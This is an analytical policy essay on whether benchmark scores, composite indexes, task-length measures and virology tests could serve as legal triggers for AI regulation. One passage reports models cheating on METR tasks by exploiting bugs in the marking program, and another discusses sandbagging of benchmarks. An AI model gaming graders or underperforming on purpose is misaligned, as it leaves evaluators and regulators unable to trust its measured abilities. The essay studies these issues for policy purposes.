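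OpenAI had shown in July that a model's score can depend heavily on the harness. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

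The amount of reasoning that the tester asks for matters as well, as the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A cut-off of 48% would have triggered a halt at the three highest of the six settings with the Standard harness, and at every setting with the Provider Adapter. A high score did not require a bigger budget, since the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

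The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is more relevant to a law concerned with what users can do, because the adapter relies on documented features that any developer using OpenAI's service can switch on. A statute that named only the Standard harness would have relied on a score that understated what OpenAI's customers could get from Astra.

Drafters could borrow a distinction from Chollet. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general-purpose settings that are open to all customers, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's early trials support ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one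 game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy that its designers had worked out, and the strategy did not carry over to the other game.

Even with this distinction, lawmakers would have to decide whether another company's software counts toward a model's score. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. If that harness counted, Anthropic would have had to halt a model already on the market because another company had written better software around it. Otherwise, the law would not account for what people could already do with the model.

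### The case that the test gave a real warning

Despite these problems, the systems that crossed the lines were often the most capable of their day. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers increased the scale of language models more than 10,000-fold. The models' scores on knowledge tests such as MMLU rose, but they still did badly on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 scores jumped when OpenAI introduced reasoning at run time, and within about a year coding agents based on that method were in wide use. Astra's jump coincided with OpenAI placing it in the highest danger class for cyberattacks in the company's own safety framework.

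A regulator watching ARC-AGI-1 would have had good reason to examine o3 in December 2024, four months before OpenAI released it. The signal would have been less clear from MMLU, because older models already scored well on it. ARC Prize claims that its test was the only one at the time that showed exactly when this kind of reasoning arrived. ARC Prize is judging its own product, but the rise in scores from 5% to 75.7% in one year is hard to dismiss.

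The record is weaker support for a halt. Two or three well-timed jumps are a small sample, and new flagship models tend to lead on many difficult tests at once. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also provided no warning in spring 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1%. A rule requiring an investigation whenever a score jumped would have used the test for what it does well, detecting new kinds of ability, without treating puzzle scores as a measure of danger.

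The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter*, from March 2025, advised the US government to have a federal office track a portfolio of benchmarks and report to policymakers on AI's abilities, risks and limits. This is closer to monitoring several tests than to a law triggered by a single score.

### The dispute over whether Astra is AGI

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* also quotes Brockman suggesting that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials, but its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that the model was "effectively reaching human parity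 on the benchmark".

Kamradt's statement is only about the benchmark. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone and a step change in ability, but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside them. Knoop said there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he found the system impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

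Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Puzzle games are poor evidence of that, and EconoTimes, in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test based on such work. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Astra's efficient use of actions is evidence of that efficiency, but only within one kind of game.

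Chollet's 2024 criterion offers a way to test Brockman's claim. ARC Prize is already planning its next benchmarks. If its designers can still find tasks that ordinary people manage easily and Astra cannot, Astra is not AGI by Chollet's standard. If they keep failing to find any, Brockman's claim will look much stronger. A statute that triggered a halt at 48% on ARC-AGI-3 would have taken effect before the answer was known. One that banned "AGI" without naming a test would have left a court to choose among these definitions.

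## Broader measures of general ability: composite scores and task length

A law could combine the results of many tests, or measure the length of the tasks a model can complete, instead of relying on one set of exam questions or puzzles. These broader measures are the strongest case for benchmark triggers. If scores on many different tests rise together, a composite score may track general ability, and dangerous ability with it, better than training compute does. A composite also measures the finished model, so it includes gains from better methods.

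*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. At the central estimate, if a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, a model of equal ability would need about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP two years later. The EU's compute threshold would miss the later model, even though both models would have the same composite score.

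### One factor behind many scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, g, explained the pattern. Researchers look for a similar pattern in AI with principal components analysis, the method used in the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. It finds the weighted combination of test scores that explains the most variation in the scores. The larger the share of variation this combination explains, the closer the tests come to measuring one thing.

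*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that a single factor explained 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. If the five tests were unrelated, that share would be about 20%. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.875, it would be (1 + 4 × 0.875)/5, or 90%. In people, the figure is typically 40–60%.

In larger samples, a general factor explains less of the variation in test scores, but still most of it. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found such a factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that it explained 65.6% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a figure of 75% for 156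 models on 10 tests.

Part of the pattern exists because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the common factor remained.

A regulator has to tell strong models apart near a cut-off, where the evidence is weaker. On four tests, the common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to establish a change, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional. Correlations also tend to shrink when all the members of a group are strong. Whatever the cause, an index that easily separates GPT-4 from GPT-2 may rank this year's leading models badly.

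### Whether dangerous ability rises with general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built a general score for 26 chat models from 12 ability tests. They compared the models' safety test results with this score and, where they could estimate it, with training compute. To measure hazardous knowledge, they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in an attack. The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

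| What the test measures | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hazardous knowledge, cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Users' preferences on Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 | −0.23 |

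Hazardous knowledge correlated closely with general ability, as supporters of a composite would hope, but compute predicted it just as well. A regulator would therefore have gained nothing by switching from compute to test scores for these models. Most of them predate developers' heavy spending on reasoning and distillation, both of which weaken the relationship between compute and ability, so repeating the analysis with current models might favour the composite.

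Even with a correlation of 0.88, about 15% of the models in the top half for general ability would be in the bottom half for hazardous biology if both measures followed bell curves.

Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. Resistance to them did not improve with general ability and, if anything, got worse. A composite score may therefore indicate what a model knows, but not how easily someone can extract that knowledge with a jailbreak. Laboratory trials give better evidence than correlations about whether hazardous-knowledge scores predict real harm.

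### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known composite built for tracking AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It borrows a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

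Each model has one ability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. For example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ability of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, but only 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

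Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. It can compare a model that took only an old test with one that took only a new test by using the scores of models that took both to estimate how much harder the new test is. This largely solves saturation, because Epoch can add hard tests without losing the comparison with older models. To get a rating, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

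The formula fixes only the differences between models, so Epoch has to choose a scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A statute with a cut-off of 150 would in effect cover every model at least as capable as GPT-5. California's first draft similarly used performance "in 2024" as its reference point.

### What a cut-off of 150 would have caught

The following table applies that cut-off to some of Epoch AI's published scores. The compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

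| Model | Release | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Caught at 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 | 5 × 10^26 | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.8 | Unknown | No |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.4 | Unknown | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.6 | Unknown | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 150.7 | Unknown | Yes |
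| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Unknown | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 9.7 × 10^24 | No |

The rule's threshold of "at least 150" would have covered GPT-5, which scored exactly 150, but not its successor, GPT-5.1, which fell 0.16 points short. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.1 runs from 147.2 to 156.2, so its true score could be on either side of the threshold. Changing the wording to "above 150" would have excluded GPT-5 too.

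Scores also change after release. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro 153.43 in the data behind the table and 153.99 in another edition, a difference more than three times GPT-5.1's shortfall. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, new results for other models can shift a model's score even when its own data stay the same, and Epoch may also revisit the two fixed points. Lawmakers would have to tie the law to one edition of the index, which would become outdated, or accept that a model could become subject to the law without changing.

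Ranking models by index score gives different results from ranking them by compute. Grok 4 took roughly 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored lower, though it came out nine months earlier. The Californian and EU compute thresholds would both cover Grok 4. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls just under the EU's threshold and scores just under 150 on the index.

If crossing the line had triggered a halt, the law would have stopped GPT-5 as OpenAI was releasing it to ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users. No known catastrophe followed the release. By April 2026 people could download Kimi K2.6, an open model with a higher score, so Larsen's reasoning about MMLU would have required raising the line after about eight months.

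That pace looks typical. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a cut-off placed 10 points above the best model would be passed in less than nine months. A cut-off defined relative to the leader would rise with the scores but would be hard for developers to plan around. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

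### A score for AGI itself

Dan Hendrycks, who led the creation of MMLU, and his colleagues proposed a more direct measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted a standard theory of human intelligence that divides mental ability into broad areas. They chose ten, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory, vision and speed, and made each worth 10% of the total score. An AI that scored 100% would count as AGI.

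GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. These totals don't show how widely the scores varied between abilities. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, but neither model earned any for storing new long-term memories.

The equal weights make sense for describing how human-like a system is, but much less sense for deciding which systems are dangerous. A model that forgets each conversation could still explain how to attack a power grid, while the ability to hear may add little to the danger. A halt at 100% would come too late if a model became dangerous at 70%. A halt at 57%, GPT-5's score, would have been based partly on how well it handled speech. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against looking only at the total, since an AI could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything new.

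Sceptics conclude more broadly that AI has no single level of ability. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and language models wrote fluent essays while miscounting the letters in a word. A measure of human intelligence can predict untested skills because people acquire abilities in broadly similar ways, whereas machines have repeatedly acquired them in an unexpected order.

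Ho and colleagues partly agree. Their method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which they say is "of course not the case". Claude models do better on a software test than the index predicts and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images, while Gemini models show the reverse. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field, and publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics.

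The objection rules out using a composite to predict every skill, but a regulatory trigger only needs a score that tends to track abilities well enough to be useful. The correlations in the studies above are strong enough for that among general-purpose chat models. However, the more closely abilities rise together, the better the composite works as a proxy and the less time a regulator may have to act between a model's first dangerous ability and the rest.

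### Measuring ability in hours of work

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures ability by the length of tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It has skilled people do well-defined tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours.
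2. It runs the model several times on each task and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve passes 50%.

If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The model then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. A law would have to specify the success rate as well as the length, because this model has a horizon of four hours at 50% reliability but only one hour at 80%. The horizon also does not show how long the model itself works, which may be a few minutes.

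Time horizons have several advantages for lawmakers. People outside AI research can understand an hour of skilled work more easily than 150 points on an index. The scale has no maximum, so METR can in principle extend it by adding longer tasks. The ability to do days of technical work without help is also more relevant to some feared dangers, such as an autonomous cyberattack, than the ability to answer exam questions.

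The measure also supports the case for composites. Ho and colleagues used an early version of their index to predict METR's horizons for models they had left out of the fit. The index explained 85% of the variation in the horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Single benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%, and SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, did worse than guessing the average horizon.

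Writing a time horizon into law would be much harder than the formula suggests. In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026, after expanding its set of tasks and changing its testing software, METR raised its estimate for the same model to 3 hours and 34 minutes. A three-hour cut-off would therefore have begun to cover GPT-5 almost six months after its release.

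Cheating causes far larger differences. A model cheats if, for example, it exploits a bug in the program that marks its work instead of doing the task. In June 2026 METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the model's cheating. That choice would have determined whether a law with a cut-off of 40 hours, or one working week, applied to the model.

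If cheating counts as success, the time horizon may include tasks the model cannot do without cheating. Counting it as failure lets a model stay under the cut-off by cheating, although a regulator has more reason to worry about a capable model that breaks the rules. A sensible statute would require testers to report the rate of cheating separately, and perhaps also make a high rate a trigger for regulation.

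METR also considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long. More money could help. If three experts each completed 20 tasks of 160 hours, the 9,600 hours of work would cost about $1 million at $100 an hour, which a government could afford. But each task would occupy an expert for a month, and the designers would have to keep the solutions out of training data and fix every flaw in the marking that a model could exploit.

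### Faults that composites inherit

Faults in individual tests carry over into composite scores, and recent audits found serious faults in some of the most respected tests. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real software problems, and a program checks whether each fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A score could therefore be too low because of bad marking or too high because of memorisation. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but later audited that test and found faults there too.

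FrontierMath, Epoch's own test of very hard mathematics, needed a similar correction. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Experts had written and reviewed the problems, but this did not prevent the errors.

Ho and colleagues included both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath in their original index. Averaging across benchmarks limits the effect of an error in any one of them. On a test with a slope of 0.08, a scoring error of 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale shifts the ability estimated from that test by about 5 ECI points. This moves the model's index by about 1.25 points if the model was rated on four equally weighted tests, and by about 0.25 points if it was rated on 20. One faulty benchmark could still push a model rated on only a few tests across a cut-off.

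Other errors affect many tests at once, and averaging cannot remove them. A developer might train on material that resembles all the popular benchmarks, or a tester might use a harness that weakens a model on every long task. Sandbagging dozens of tests is harder than sandbagging one, but a developer could do it by supplying a version of its model that reasons less before it answers. It could also try to keep the model out of the index by refusing access, unless the law required testing.

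Safeguards raise a similar difficulty. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, passed some flagged prompts to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks when Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 for its own composite score. Evaluators had to choose between measuring Fable 5 alone and measuring what customers would get. Regulators would need the first measurement for a law about theft of the model's weights, and something closer to the second for a law about public access.

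### Whether combining tests repairs the problem

Luck, isolated errors and saturation affect a composite less than a single test, but whoever maintains the composite has more discretion. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would effectively double its weight, even with the same questions and answers.

Updates to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index can change its scores substantially. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reports that the company replaced three older tests in January 2026, and the top score fell from 73 to 50. A law with a cut-off of 60 would have covered the leading model in December but no model in January. Artificial Analysis (2026) made further changes in September, including a fix to stop one coding test from counting slow but correct programs as failures.

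These updates keep an index useful to researchers, but a developer facing a legal penalty would want notice of changes, a fixed method and a right to appeal. The maintainer would also need to be independent of the companies being regulated. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI and some of its staff helped write the paper, although Epoch controls the index. Nothing suggests that this biased the results, but a government could hardly let a regulated company fund the measure used to set its duties.

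No known law or bill from 2026 uses a composite score as its trigger. The nearest example is a company's internal practice. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of third-party notes, describes how Anthropic built a similar index from public and internal tests when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview under its own safety policy. Anthropic used the index to track how abilities progressed over time.

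Regulators could do the same and investigate when progress speeds up, instead of when one model passes a fixed score. Ho and colleagues simulated such an alarm. It typically detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also went off in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. That error rate might be tolerable if the alarm led only to closer testing. They also applied the method to real data and found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast in spring 2024, shortly before reasoning models arrived. The alarm would not have gone off, because its threshold was a factor of 2.

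## Virology tests and a laboratory trial: does a high score mean danger?

Models with high general scores also tend to know more hazardous biology, but that knowledge is dangerous only if somebody can use it. The best evidence on whether people can use it comes from virology. Researchers have given leading models hard questions about work with viruses, and have also measured the uplift those models give people in a real laboratory. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without one.

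### The Virology Capabilities Test

Researchers, mainly from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025. It measures how well a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, virologists with PhDs wrote and checked the test's 322 questions. They aimed for questions that require practical experience and can't be answered with a web search. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a newer model's results, notes that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material.

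Each question lists several statements, and a model earns the point only by picking out every true one, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. This makes the percentages look low. Someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time gets a five-statement question right only 22% of the time (0.74^5). At 85% per statement the figure is 44%, and with pure guessing it is about 3%.

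The real scores were close to those examples. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to TIME. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

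All but one of the leading models in the original study scored above the expert average. A law that halted every model above that average would have stopped almost the whole industry in spring 2025.

Such a law would also have had to specify a version of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full benchmark, not 322, and uses only the 107 that need no images. On 107 questions, chance alone can move a score near 50% by more than nine points either way.

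### What novices gained on written tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested whether AI could help people without training answer biology questions. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from several tests, alternating between AI and ordinary internet research. On the VCT, they scored 5.1% with the internet alone, not much better than guessing, and 27.7% with AI. The comparison experts scored 22.2%.

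Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. A larger group with programming experience completed some of these sets. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer with AI to the odds without it. AI gave no advantage on one long virology task, where people scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. Everyone doing that task had received the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that people therefore didn't need help finding information.

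These tasks were all on paper or on a computer, so they could not show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of that question. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

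The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory work. Those in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues chose these companies partly because their models did well on the VCT. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

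The five tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Before the trial began, the researchers decided that their main measure of success would be completing all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three. The table compares this result with the novices' scores on the VCT.

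| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | 27.7% | 5.1% | 5.4 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |

The AI group did better at growing cells, though chance could plausibly explain the gap (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them.

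Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI reducing the chance of success by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half. They put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%.

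### What the trial could not detect

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The observed rates were much lower, and at those rates a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, although the pooled estimate is evidence against a very large average effect.

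A rare success could also be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose AI raised a beginner's chance of completing some dangerous project from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a trial with 77 people using AI, the chance that none succeeded would be 0.999^77, or about 93%. The researchers would probably see no difference between the groups, even though AI had made success ten times as likely.

The trial included only novices, so it provides no evidence about how much AI would help trained biologists. Hong and colleagues suggest that AI might help people with training more, because they can recognise bad advice and ask more precise questions. A trained biologist who lacks only one skill may also be more dangerous than a beginner.

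Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. The closest thing is a new analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the 2025 conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice. It also shows a 2026 model recommending the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong ones. This is a reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not show that a beginner could act on the better advice.

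### Why good answers did not produce good laboratory work

The trial's relevance to later models depends on what held the AI group back. If it was mainly a lack of hands-on skill, better text will help only a little, but if it was mainly wrong advice, that problem may already be less common.

There is evidence for both explanations. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. The models also frequently produced incorrect sequences and named the wrong materials on the DNA task. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with the experience to write VCT questions would have caught some of those errors, but beginners often could not.

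A VCT question already describes a problem clearly and in technical language, but a beginner whose cells have died may not know which details to mention, or that anything went wrong earlier. The test's designers also chose questions that are hard to search for, which are not necessarily the ones that matter most to whether an experiment works. A model can beat experts on difficult problems and still fail a beginner by recommending the wrong item from a stock list.

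Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that an attacker would also need a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Active Site provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so its results could overstate what AI would let a lone beginner achieve. They could also understate it, because participants had only eight weeks.

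Even a large effect in the laboratory would not increase the danger by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated fivefold uplift in a hypothetical repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That estimate is a judgement, but a doubling would still be serious.

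### Righetti's case for harder tests

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had anticipated the problem in a 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. He argued that, at each stage of testing, passing does not clearly show that a model is dangerous, although failing suggests that it is probably safe. A model that knows obscure facts about viruses may be unable to fix a failed experiment, and one that can fix an experiment for an expert may be unable to teach a beginner. If a model does help beginners with laboratory exercises, sceptics can reply that the exercises were easier than making a weapon.

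Some invented numbers show why. Suppose one leading model in ten is dangerous, and every dangerous model passes an easy test, as do 90% of the harmless ones. A model that fails must be harmless. A model that passes has a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.81), or 11%, chance of being dangerous, barely above the original 10%. Now suppose 80% of the dangerous models pass a harder test, but only 5% of the harmless ones do. A pass then raises the probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%, which could justify far more burdensome action.

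However, failing a harder test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. In this example, a model that fails still has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as a false alarm would regulate any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, including this one.

Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that nearly everyone would find convincing. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with AI and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, a space like a garage laboratory and perhaps three months. They would have to find the instructions, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. The 2025 trial was a step in this direction, but its participants worked on separate tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped.

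He also asked how many people would have to succeed before the result justified drastic action, giving 5% and 50% as examples. A fixed percentage would be a poor choice because some people succeed without AI. On the trial's easier version of the work, 6.6% of the people without AI completed the core tasks, so a 5% cut-off would have justified drastic action even if the models had contributed nothing. A sensible cut-off would be based on the difference in success rates between people with and without AI.

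The other half of Righetti's argument, that failure is reassuring, holds only if the testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a minimum for a model's abilities but never a maximum. In one hacking test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. With better software around it, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt.

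The test must also measure a skill that an attacker needs. If an attacker could cause the same harm another way, a model could fail the test and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers publish and defend assumptions like these, and that outside experts check them, before a low score is used to argue that a model is safe.

### The risk of waiting for proof

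Convincing trials take time. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. The AI group had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. If a law required regulators to wait for a new trial before restricting any model, they would often be acting on evidence about models that developers had already replaced. Righetti warned in 2024 that models might soon match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures.

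There are also reasons not to rely on beginners' lack of skill in the meantime. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, written for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and colleagues (2026) write that biosecurity professionals risk depending on it too much. The trial gives this view some support, because more than half of the internet-only group succeeded in growing cells, a task that was supposed to be difficult for people who had never watched an expert do it.

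*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), however, warns governments against mandating assessments that lack theoretical validity or rigorous methods. This is a strong argument against a halt based on the VCT. The trial suggests that uplift is uncertain, but a halt would certainly do great harm, including to people who use the same models for medical research.

The argument against precautions that leave a model in use is weaker. Ho and Berg did not think the biology tests of 2025 provided strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make weapons. They still considered Anthropic "largely justified" in adding protections to a model when the company could not rule out the danger. A score above the expert average could reasonably trigger better security, stricter filters on dangerous requests and a laboratory trial. The trial results could then show whether to relax those measures or go further.

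### Models that design biology but cannot take the test

The VCT can also fail to flag a model that matters for biological risk. Models that process DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary language could not answer its questions or those on MMLU.

Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute designed complete genomes using Evo 2, the DNA model that fell far below California's compute threshold, and its predecessor, Evo 1. Sixteen of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Viruses of this type do not infect people, and doctors may be able to use them to treat bacterial infections. But Ho and Berg note that design tools could do more than language models to increase the severity of the worst attacks, since language models mainly spread existing abilities to more people.

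President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, tried to cover such models with its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Developers of models above that threshold had to report their training plans, security and safety test results to the federal government.

Even that threshold would have missed Evo 1, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion DNA letters. By the usual estimate, training it took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the limit. A developer could also have avoided the limit by mixing biological sequences with a larger amount of ordinary text, because the order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have applied instead.

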